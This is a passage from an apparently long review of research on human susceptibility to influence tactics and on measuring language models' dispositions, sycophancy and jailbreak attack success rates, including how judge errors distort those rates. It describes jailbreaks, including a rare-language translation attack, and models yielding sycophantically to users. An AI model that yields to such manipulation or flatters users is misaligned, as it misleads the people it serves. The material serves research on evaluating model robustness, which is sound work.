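| Authority | People defer to experts | A dentist recommends a toothpaste |
| Commitment | People act in line with what they have said or done | A customer who has signed up goes on to buy |
| Liking | People agree more readily to requests from those they like | A shopper prefers a store because of its staff |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | A free trial leads to a subscription |
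| Scarcity | People value what is hard to get | A shop says that few items are left |
| Social proof | People follow others, especially when unsure | A traveller picks a hotel by its reviews |
| Unity | People favour members of their own group | A request comes from a fellow alumnus |

Some traits correspond closely to one principle of influence. In 1995, Cialdini, Trost and Newsom used a questionnaire to measure how much people value being consistent. High scorers showed the usual commitment effects, such as agreeing to a larger request after granting a small one, while low scorers did not. This is fairly direct evidence that a trait can affect how well a tactic works. It is less surprising than a link with a broad trait would be, because the questionnaire measures the same tendency that the tactic relies on.

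Studies of how the Big Five traits relate to Cialdini's principles of persuasion mostly measure both with questionnaires. Alslaity and Tran had 279 people complete a 44-item personality test and then rate sentences representing Cialdini's six original principles for online shopping, for film recommendations and with no particular setting. Personality, culture and the setting mattered more than age or sex. But the study measured how people expected to respond or thought they responded, without testing whether they then bought anything or chose a different film.

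People are often wrong about what influences them, so self-reports can understate how well a tactic such as social proof works. In a 2008 study of household energy use in California, Jessica Nolan and colleagues found that residents rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important reason to save energy, yet it was the best predictor of how much energy they said they saved. In a second study, information about neighbours' behaviour reduced energy use more than other appeals did, although residents thought it had motivated them least.

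Questionnaires can also create an apparent link between personality and persuadability. People who tend to agree with any statement will rate themselves as both co-operative and easily influenced, even if they are no easier to influence than anyone else. To rule this out, researchers need to measure the trait by questionnaire and the outcome by behaviour.

The results for particular pairs of traits and principles have also been inconsistent. The thesis *Personality and Influence* suggests that the Big Five traits may be too broad, and divides each into narrower aspects. Agreeableness, for example, covers both compassion and politeness. A compassionate person might respond to a story of hardship, while a polite one might find it hard to refuse a superior. The two could then have the same overall agreeableness score even though different tactics worked on them.

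Culture can also change which tactics work best. Alslaity and Tran cite a survey of 88 Nigerians in which commitment, reciprocity and authority had the most influence and scarcity the least. In a comparison with Canadians, authority and scarcity stood out among Nigerians, and reciprocity and liking among Canadians. The scarcity findings are compatible if scarcity was the weakest principle among Nigerians but still affected them more than it affected Canadians. The tactic that ranks highest within a group therefore need not be the one to which the group is unusually susceptible.

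### Leading questions, pressure and orders

Some of the best-developed behavioural tests come from police interviews, where a suggestible witness may give false evidence. The forensic psychologist Gísli Gudjonsson published the first version of his suggestibility scale in 1984. The interviewer reads a short story aloud, asks the person to recall it, and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The interviewer then firmly tells the person that they have made mistakes, whatever their answers were, and asks all the questions again.

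The test produces two scores. *Yield* is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with at first. *Shift* is the number of answers the person changes after the criticism. Gudjonsson adds them to get total suggestibility, but people with the same total can respond quite differently. Someone with a Yield of 9 and a Shift of 1 accepts false premises but then holds firm, while someone with a Yield of 2 and a Shift of 8 notices most of the false premises but gives way when criticised. Gudjonsson links Yield more closely to memory and intellectual ability, and Shift more closely to anxiety and coping with pressure.

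He distinguishes both from compliance, which is going along with a demand without necessarily believing it is right. His 1989 compliance scale consists of 20 true-or-false statements about eagerness to please and avoiding conflict. A suggestible suspect might come to believe he was at the scene of a crime, while a compliant one might sign a confession he knows to be false to end the interview. In Gudjonsson's work, people who said they had confessed falsely scored higher on both scales than suspects who had resisted interrogation. However, they took the tests afterwards, so the experience may have affected their scores.

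In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give increasingly severe electric shocks to another person, who was really an actor receiving none. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) studied 66 people who had taken part in a French version staged as a television game show. Eight months later, interviewers measured their personalities by telephone during what appeared to be an unrelated opinion poll. Agreeable and conscientious people had given stronger shocks.

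The result for conscientiousness contrasts with the large phishing task described earlier, in which conscientious people did better. One explanation is that careful people check emails but also follow instructions and finish what they have agreed to do, so the same trait would protect them from one tactic and expose them to another. But the study that produced this result had only 66 people, so it could detect only fairly large effects and may have overestimated them.

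In Milgram's experiments, the situation affected obedience more than personality is likely to. In a well-known version, 65% of participants continued to the highest shock. Only about a fifth did when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 10% did when two supposed fellow participants refused to continue.

### Trust and gullibility

The psychologist Julian Rotter argued in 1980 that trusting people are not necessarily gullible. He distinguished trust, a willingness to believe people when there is no particular reason to doubt them, from gullibility, which is continuing to believe them despite having reason to doubt them.

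Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this distinction in Japan, in work published in 1999. They gave people information suggesting that someone was or was not trustworthy, and asked them to predict that person's behaviour. High trusters expected more honesty from a stranger they knew nothing about, but they were also more sensitive to signs of dishonesty. For example, after a bad sign, a high truster's estimate of the chance that a stranger will keep a promise might fall from 80% to 40%, while a low truster's might fall only from 50% to 40%.

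Yamagishi proposes that trust and skill at judging people reinforce each other. People who can spot a cheat can deal with strangers more safely, and those dealings give them practice. People who distrust everyone avoid the risk but learn less about whom to trust. Carter and Weber similarly found in 2010 that more trusting people were better at detecting lies in videos of job interviews.

This is consistent with the studies in which trusting people were easier to phish. High trusters' greater sensitivity to warning signs helps only if there are signs to notice, and a well-made phishing email may contain few. Their initial assumption that others are trustworthy would then make them easier to fool. Asking people how much they trust others measures only this initial assumption, so a test of gullibility has to vary the warning signs and measure how far people's beliefs change.

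### Recognising an attempt at persuasion

People also differ in what they know about persuasion. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term *persuasion knowledge* in 1994 for people's beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. A customer who recognises a compliment on a coat as a sales tactic may conclude that the salesman wants a sale rather than that the coat suits her.

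Using knowledge of influence tactics takes attention. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people occupied with the interaction were less likely than observers to suspect a salesperson's motives, unless they were obvious. Someone can therefore know a tactic well and still miss it when busy. This may be one reason tests of security knowledge predict so poorly who will fall for phishing.

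Training can help people recognize an influence tactic, but they also have to believe that it could work on them. In a 2002 series of experiments, Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught people to distinguish real experts in advertisements from people who were only presented as authorities. The training made advertisements with false authorities less persuasive and those with real ones more persuasive, so it did not simply make people suspicious of everything. The training worked best after the researchers showed participants that an advertisement had fooled them.

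A warning alone is less dependable, because it can produce either resistance or agreement, as Wood and Quinn (2003) explain in *Forewarned and forearmed*. A person who wants to protect an existing opinion may prepare objections. But someone who expects a highly persuasive message may shift towards it in advance, because changing her mind early is less damaging to her self-esteem than being persuaded by the message. Others moderate their views to appear open-minded. The effect of a warning may therefore depend on the recipient's motives, which makes it hard to treat persuasion knowledge as a fixed amount that each person has.

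### Messages matched to personality

If people respond to different tactics, a persuader should do better by matching the message to the person. In 1985 Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono tested this with self-monitoring, the tendency to adapt one's behaviour to the social setting. High self-monitors preferred advertisements that stressed a product's social image, and low self-monitors preferred those that stressed its quality.

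Jacob Hirsh and colleagues applied the idea to the Big Five personality traits in 2012. They showed 324 people five advertisements for the same phone, each designed for people high in a different trait. Participants tended to rate an advertisement more favourably if it suited their personality. Like much of the research on Cialdini's principles, though, the study measured ratings rather than behaviour.

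In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues tested whether people respond more to advertisements that match their personality, using Facebook advertisements that reached about 3.5 million people. They inferred users' extraversion or openness from pages the users had liked. Matched advertisements received up to 40% more clicks and produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random. Its delivery system selects users who seem likely to respond, so the difference in clicks may come partly from one advertisement reaching more responsive users than another.

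Research generally supports matching influence tactics to the person. A 2022 meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests by Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that matching messages to people's motives helped on average. Palm and Tims (2025) reviewed the research on personality in *The influence of personality traits on the effect of persuasion strategies*. According to *When Influence Backfires*, a summary of the review, it covered 80 studies from 1982 to 2024 and found that matched strategies worked significantly better than uniform ones, while mismatched strategies could backfire.

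Matching a message to a person's traits does not always work. In an experiment with pairs of advertisements, people did not form more favourable attitudes when both advertisements suited their level of extraversion. Many studies also leave out a neutral message, which makes it impossible to tell whether matching helped or mismatching hurt. Suppose that a matched message persuades 30% of people and a mismatched one 20%. The whole difference comes from the mismatch if a neutral message also persuades 30%, but from matching if the neutral message persuades 20%.

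Matching can also work at the level of whole cultures. *The Influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) pooled 133 samples, with 29,338 people from 22 countries. Appeals to emotion did relatively better than appeals to belief in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group than on the individual. A difference between countries need not hold between people within one country, so this is weak evidence about individual personality.

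### Is there a general persuadability?

A general trait of persuadability would make a person easier to influence across many topics and tactics. In the 1950s Irving Janis and Peter Field looked for such a trait by giving high-school students messages on several unrelated topics and measuring how much their opinions changed. Students who changed their opinions more on one topic tended to do so on others, but the correlations were mostly weak. These measured changes are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire. However, all the messages were written arguments, so the study provides little evidence about susceptibility to pressure, flattery or a false story.

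Self-reports on the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale give a similar picture. The reliability figures that Modic and colleagues give for their main sample imply that questions in the same group correlate at about .54 on average, and questions in different groups at about .23. People who describe themselves as open to one sort of influence are therefore somewhat more likely to describe themselves as open to others. A general tendency to agree with statements may explain some of this overlap. The full scale's reliability is very high (.948), but that doesn't show that it measures a single trait, because with 54 questions even weak correlations produce a high figure.

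Some people do seem more persuadable than others in general, but this tendency is weak, and a person's response to one tactic poorly predicts their response to another. The evidence that traits interact with tactics is strongest when the trait is narrow and closely related to the tactic, as preference for consistency is to commitment tactics. It is weaker for the Big Five, where few studies measure behaviour and the results often conflict.

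Some of that conflict is to be expected from small studies. René Weber and Lucy Popova took 206 effect sizes from meta-analyses of persuasion and found a median *r* of only .11. Effects that small are hard to detect, and interactions are even harder. Suppose a tactic raises compliance by 20 percentage points among people high in a trait and by 10 among people low in it. The average effect is 15 points and the interaction, the difference between the groups, is 10, but the interaction's margin of error is twice as large. A study would need about nine times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect.

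## Can the dispositions of a language model be measured?

To find out whether deferential or suspicious models are easier to manipulate, researchers first have to measure how deferential or suspicious a model is. They can ask the model to describe itself, score its behaviour in many situations, or examine its internal activity. These methods often give different results, partly because "the model" can mean several things.

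### What has the disposition?

A disposition could belong to a model's weights, to its system prompt, or to the persona it plays in a conversation. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to text. A company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. The persona may change during the conversation.

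Suppose a model accepts an expert's mistaken correction 20% of the time with no system prompt, but 60% of the time when a system prompt tells it to act as a junior clerk. A bank that uses the model with that prompt needs the second figure. A researcher comparing the weights of two models needs an average over many system prompts, since the result with any single prompt could be unusual.

| What has the disposition | What the researcher holds constant | What the researcher varies |
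|---|---|---|
| The weights | The weights | System prompts and conversations |
| The weights with a system prompt | The weights and the system prompt | Conversations |
| The persona in a conversation | The weights, the system prompt and the conversation so far | The next question |

A model's persona can change substantially. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant persona to a direction in a model's internal activity, and reports that some ordinary conversations move the model away from that persona. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), models gave nearly the same personality scores each time under neutral conditions, but the scores shifted when researchers described different locations or events. Scores shifted more in some agent systems, which are software that has models plan and carry out tasks. Conscientiousness fell several times as far in one such system, AutoGen, as in another,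 CAMEL. A model's score when tested alone may therefore not apply to an agent that runs on it.

### Asking the model

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure a model's dispositions. The researcher asks the model to rate statements, such as one about being talkative, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the researcher reverses their scores, turning a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2. The average is the model's score for the trait. The test should be reliable (give consistent results) and valid (measure what it is supposed to measure).

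Models' tendency to agree with whatever they read threatens the validity of personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measures this tendency by subtracting the average reversed score on the opposite statements from the average score on the direct ones. If a model answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", the second answer is reversed to 2, and the difference is 4 − 2 = 2. The average was close to zero among more than a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. Sühr and colleagues think the bias may come from training on the preferences of people who like models to agree with them. If so, it undermines the questionnaire but may itself be a sign of sycophancy.

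A test must also work the same way for everyone who takes it. *Position* (2025) gives the formal condition, *measurement invariance*: among individuals with the same level of a trait, the distribution of answers must not depend on which group they belong to. Without it, a score of 4 for agreeableness could mean different things for a person and a model. Sühr and colleagues checked this by giving a 60-item Big Five test to three models, each playing 100 personas. People's answers fall into five groups, one for each trait, but no model's answers showed this pattern. The usual reliability statistic did not reveal the problem, since it was .92 for GPT-4 and .87 for people.

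Those models date from 2023, but newer ones also give inconsistent answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models questionnaires with the questions in 250 different orders, and reworded each question 100 times. They turned off random word choice for most of these tests, so the variation in those tests came from the changes to the questions. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Asking models to reason before answering usually made their answers vary more. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation could greatly increase the variation in small models. Replacing statements about human experience with ones that suit a model made no difference.

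A standard deviation of 0.3 on each question need not make a trait score unreliable. If the errors were independent, averaging nine questions would reduce it to 0.1. But a particular order of questions may push several answers in the same direction, and averaging then reduces the error less. Even small errors matter when models have similar scores, which may well happen after training has made them all open, agreeable and calm.

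### Evidence for coherent profiles

The best evidence that models have coherent personality profiles comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes it as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular chatbots. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five tests, one with 300 statements and one with 44. Each model answered 1,250 times, with different short biographies and wording around the questions. For GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, scores for the same trait on the two tests correlated at .90 on average. For models trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, the correlations were close to zero.

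In the larger instruction-trained models, high agreeableness was correlated with low scores on a questionnaire about aggression, as it is in people. When asked to show a trait at one of nine levels, 11 of the 12 models tested had scores that closely followed the requested level.

However, these correlations compare different runs of the same model. A correlation of .90 means that a biography that raises GPT-4o's agreeableness score on one test also raises it on the other. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is more agreeable than another model, or that it would behave agreeably. The aggression measure was also a questionnaire, so a model that had learned which answers go together in people could answer consistently without acting accordingly. Serapio-García and colleagues found that requested traits also affected the social media posts that models wrote, but writing in the style of a requested character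 is still close to following the request. Their results are good evidence that training in following instructions makes self-descriptions coherent, but they don't show whether the descriptions are true.

### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

A behavioural test puts the model in situations where high and low levels of a trait would lead to different actions. The researcher runs each situation many times and counts how often the model takes the action that shows the trait. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, built such a test from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned the questionnaires' statements into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible actions. The models replied to each request 20 times in their own words, and a judge model decided which action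 each reply recommended. The judge's decisions matched the researchers' on all 100 replies in a random check.

All 25 models described themselves as low in impulsiveness, yet in scenarios that divided human respondents, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the scenarios may have made the impulsive choice attractive. A more telling result is that the models' self-descriptions often failed to predict how they ranked against each other in the scenarios. However, the scenarios measure the advice a model gives, and a model that advises a user to be assertive may not be assertive with the user.

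*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared the self-descriptions of 12 models with their behaviour in tasks from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of conformity. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

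This may be too hard a test, since broad traits also predict specific behaviour poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. A follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour it then tested. The table shows how well the models' answers predicted their behaviour in the same conversation and in a separate one.

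| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |

For sycophancy, the models' self-descriptions were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (*r* = .59), but their behaviour was not (−.02). The questionnaire seems to have influenced the models' later behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tend to adopt it. A researcher who gives the questionnaire and the test in one conversation could therefore mistake this influence for a disposition. The honesty result shows that self-descriptions are sometimes related to behaviour, although only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive link across conversations when the researchers pooled all the tasks.

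Like the work of Serapio-García and colleagues, both studies mainly examine variation within each model. To predict which models are easy to manipulate, one needs to know whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others actually are. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this. The study's 300 items concern things that models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, so it avoids the objection that questionnaires designed for humans don't suit models. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent groups: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then had 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

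Across the five groups, self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings at only .09 on average, with a margin of error from −.07 to .18. Unreliable ratings can't fully explain so low a figure. An unreliable measure does limit how high a correlation can go:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

For guardedness, the models' questionnaire scores had a correlation of −.14 with people's ratings. The ratings had a reliability of .62, so even a perfect questionnaire could only have reached about .79. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation for deference (−.10) is less informative because people's ratings of deference were much less reliable (.31). Verbosity had the highest correlation, .40, but with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

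Contreras also found two pitfalls in quick checks of a questionnaire. Direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders (*r* = −.07). For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with ratings by judge models (.53) than with ratings by people (.18), so a researcher who used only judge models would have thought the questionnaire was valid.

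A model's self-descriptions can also fail to reflect changes in its behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models personas of different strengths and tracked them through long conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, models with strong personas raised their ratings of how strongly they showed the persona by 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

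### Looking inside the model

A third approach looks for a trait in a model's activations, the numbers that it computes while it processes text. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can start from nothing more than a plain-language description of the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open models. It works as follows:

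1. The researcher prepares instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions whose answers could reveal it.
2. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept only pairs in which the first answer scored at least 50 and the second scored less.
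4. The researcher records the activations at one layer, or stage, of the model's computation and averages them over each answer.
5. The researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's:

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

A persona vector is a direction, and a new answer's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) in answers with the trait and (1, 1) in answers without it. The persona vector would be the difference, (2, 0), so only the first activation would affect the score. A new answer at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5, which is closer to the average with the trait (3) than to the average without it (1). Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

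Researchers can also steer a model by adding the vector to its activations to strengthen the trait, or subtracting it to weaken the trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), scores on a Big Five questionnaire changed almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that persona-vector scores rose with the level of the trait requested in the system prompt. Both results suggest that the vectors capture the intended trait. But the first relies on a questionnaire and the second on requested personalities, so neither shows that a vector predicts how a model will behave when nobody has asked for the trait.

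Zeng and colleagues compared how strongly each trait appeared without steering and how much steering added. In both models, all nine traits that concern carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were already strong without steering. If these traits are strong in every model, they can't explain why some models are easier to manipulate than others. Sycophancy was weak by default but increased sharply with steering. This shows that steering can make the models sycophantic, but not how often they are sycophantic in normal use.

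A persona vector reflects the judge's idea of the trait, because the judge picks the examples that define it. Zeng and colleagues used one of the two models they examined as the judge, though it gave similar results to a different judge when both rated a third model on three traits. The method also requires access to activations, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models. Because every model has its own activations, scores from different models are not comparable. Persona vectors are therefore better suited to tracking one model over time, such as whether it becomes more sycophantic during a conversation, than to ranking different models.

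### Asking observers

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people who read its conversations. It is designed for topics such as relationship problems, where there is no correct answer to check the chatbot against. Rehani and colleagues used dictionary definitions and earlier research to write 30 statements about nine possible aspects of sycophancy. In three studies, 877 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers used the first two studies to find out which statements people answered alike, and cut the list to 16 and then to eight. The third study confirmed the result with new readers and conversations.

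Three of the eight statements concern uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint. Another three concern obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, and two concern excitement about the conversation. On the five-point scale, chatbots instructed to agree and flatter scored 4.09 in the second study, while those instructed to challenge the user scored 2.70. In the third study, the scores were 3.94 and 2.92.

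Readers also rated the chatbot's other qualities. The table gives the correlations in the second and third studies.

| Other rating | Whole scale | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .32, .24 | .34, .34 | .09, −.06 | .45, .45 |
| Agreeableness | .47, .26 | .48, .32 | .29, .04 | .35, .36 |
| Trust | −.08, −.11 | −.01, .02 | −.26, −.34 | .24, .25 |

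Chatbots that seemed sycophantic also seemed empathetic and agreeable. This may partly reflect the reader's general impression of the chatbot, since the same person made all the ratings after reading one conversation. Sycophancy was only weakly related to trust overall, because readers trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more.

The scale counts agreement even when the user is right, so it can't distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement. It also counts enthusiasm. Raising both excitement ratings from 3 to 5 would add half a point to a chatbot's total, even if it didn't flatter users more. That is more than a third of the gap between the two kinds of chatbot in the second study.

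Rehani and colleagues also had three models apply the scale to 838 conversations. The models separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people did, but they may have formed one overall impression and applied it to every statement. On excitement, for example, people rated the two kinds only 0.4 points apart, while the models rated them about two points apart. The work also does not yet show that the scale can compare ordinary models, because the differences came from instructions to be sycophantic or not. Showing that would require each model to hold many conversations on the same topics without such instructions.

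### Six dispositions to test without an attack

Behavioural tests seem best for comparing models, since self-descriptions correspond poorly to behaviour and persona vectors don't share a scale across models. Among people, narrow traits that closely match a tactic have the best record of predicting its effect, so the candidates below are narrow too. Each test should use many situations, each in its own conversation, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. To check reliability, a researcher can score two halves of the situations separately and see whether they rank the models alike.

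- Deference to authority: Give the model two conflicting answers to a harmless question, one from an expert and one from a layperson, and ask which it prefers. Then swap the labels. The score is how much more often the model prefers an answer when it comes from the expert.
- Yielding under repeated pressure: In the conformity test that Han and colleagues used, the model gives its opinion on a moral dilemma and then answers again after seeing a user's opposing view. A longer version would repeat the disagreement over several turns without adding any arguments. A control that only repeats the question would show how often the model changes its answer anyway.
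- Warmth: Have people rate the model's friendliness and empathy in everyday conversations. The user should not be seeking approval, because warmth would then be hard to tell from sycophancy. The empathy scenarios of Taubenfeld and colleagues offer a second measure, though a model can recommend kindness in a cold tone.
- Confidence in its own knowledge: Han and colleagues asked factual questions, half of which included invented names or things, and recorded the model's confidence when it first answered and again on review. Confidence and accuracy need separate scores. If two models are both 80% confident on average, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, only the second is overconfident.
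- Suspicion: Guardedness, as Contreras measures it, comes close but mostly concerns caution about ambiguous requests. A more direct test would have the model process routine documents, some with innocent mistakes such as a total that doesn't add up. The score is how often it questions the faulty documents minus how often it questions the sound ones. Asking it outright to look for mistakes in a separate run would show whether a low score comes from a lack of suspicion or a lack of skill.
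- Consistency with earlier turns: Insert one of two equally reasonable choices, picked at random, as the model's own earlier answer. After some unrelated conversation, ask a question on which the choice has a bearing. The score is how far the later answer follows the inserted one. This differs from keeping a stable character, which *Stick to your Role!* (2024) tested by having models play many characters and checking whether those characters kept the same order on each value from one conversation to another. Every model was less stable than people are.

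## What does an attack success rate say about a model?

To test whether a disposition predicts manipulation, researchers have to measure the outcome as carefully as the disposition. For jailbreaks, the outcome is usually the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge marks as successful. This rate depends partly on the model, but changing the requests, the attack or the judge can move it by tens of percentage points.

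### The rate as an estimate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates support for a party. Three things define that probability: what counts as success, which population of requests the tested ones represent, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts he gets and whether he can change the model's settings.

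An attack success rate measured on a small sample is imprecise. If the true rate is 20% and a researcher tries 100 requests once each, the measured rate will usually fall between about 12% and 28%. More requests would narrow this range but would not correct for unsuitable requests or a poor judge.

Two attack success rates are worth comparing only if the underlying probabilities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition.

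A poor choice of requests can violate the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. Models in that study had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Ten of the requests concerned political activities that OpenAI's usage policy was supposed to forbid. Complying with one of these would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A test like this would make a helpful model look unsafe for answering ordinary questions.

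### How the judge's errors change the rate

A judge's hit rate is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful. Its false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successful. Together they determine the rate a study should expect to report:

expected rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose that 20% of attacks succeed against each of two models, and that the judge detects 90% of the successful attacks on each. The judge mistakes more failed attacks on the second model for successes, perhaps because that model refuses in long, helpful-sounding replies.

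| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Successes the judge finds | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 |
| Failures it counts as successes | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| Expected rate | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The second model looks much easier to jailbreak, although the two are equally robust. Testing more requests would only make the false difference look more certain.

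The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The expected measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made such errors with other models. In another of their tests, a rule-based judge measured an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

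These errors are a particular danger for research on dispositions, because a disposition can affect a model's style. If a judge mistook friendly, talkative refusals for compliance, warmth would correlate with the measured success rate even if warm models were no easier to jailbreak. Researchers can correct for this if people label a sample of each model's replies, which gives the judge's error rates for that model:

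true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second model in the table, this gives (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20.

### How well judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 responses. The best, JADES, divides a request into parts and scores how well the response answers each one. It matched the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JADES's developers also created the first set, but JADES did best on the second set too. StrongREJECT, which checks for refusal and then grades the quality of the answer, came second.

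A JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, did worse. It agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the responses it marked as successful were failures. Mu's figures imply that it would have reported a success rate of about 26%, while people found 22%. The two rates are close because the judge also missed some successes, but it would still be a poor guide to which requests had succeeded.

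*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested four judges on responses from four open models, and on average the judges did little better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and they considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 harmful. The main test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Because the sample left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily, the result doesn't contradict Mu's.

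The judges' accuracy also varied with the model under test. On replies to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time when the replies came from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% when they came from Gemma-27B. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

### When a different judge changes the ranking

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack, which translated the requests into rarely spoken languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Changing the judge moved this attack from first place to last. A check of one model's final answers showed that this happened because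 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English.

The order of the *models* did not change. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2, under all three judges in the study. Other comparisons also found that rankings of models were more stable than the rates themselves:

- Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. It assessed six models' replies to 400 plain harmful requests.
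- *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of risks specific to Korean culture, combined the verdicts of two judges on 12 models in different ways.
- *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand physical risks, had two other judges rescore five models.
- *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that work with both text and images, compared human raters with three judge models and their combined score.

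| Comparison | Change in the figures | Change in the order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Up to 24.2 points for one model | Some models in the middle swapped places |
| *KSAFE-MM* | Average rate between 13.8% and 30.9% on one part of the test | The most and least vulnerable models stayed the same |
| *EmbodiSafety* | At most 1.5 points | Three nearly tied models changed places on one of two tests |
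| *UniSAFE* | Minor | None |

The changes in *EmbodiSafety* may be small because it scores accuracy against reference answers, which leaves less to the judge. In Zhang's study, which left more open, results for copyright requests changed by 39.6 points between versions of the instructions, while no other category changed by more than 5.4. People can reasonably dispute which copyright requests are harmful. On average, switching between two versions changed the order of roughly one of the 15 pairs of models, or roughly two when Zhang also varied the judge model.

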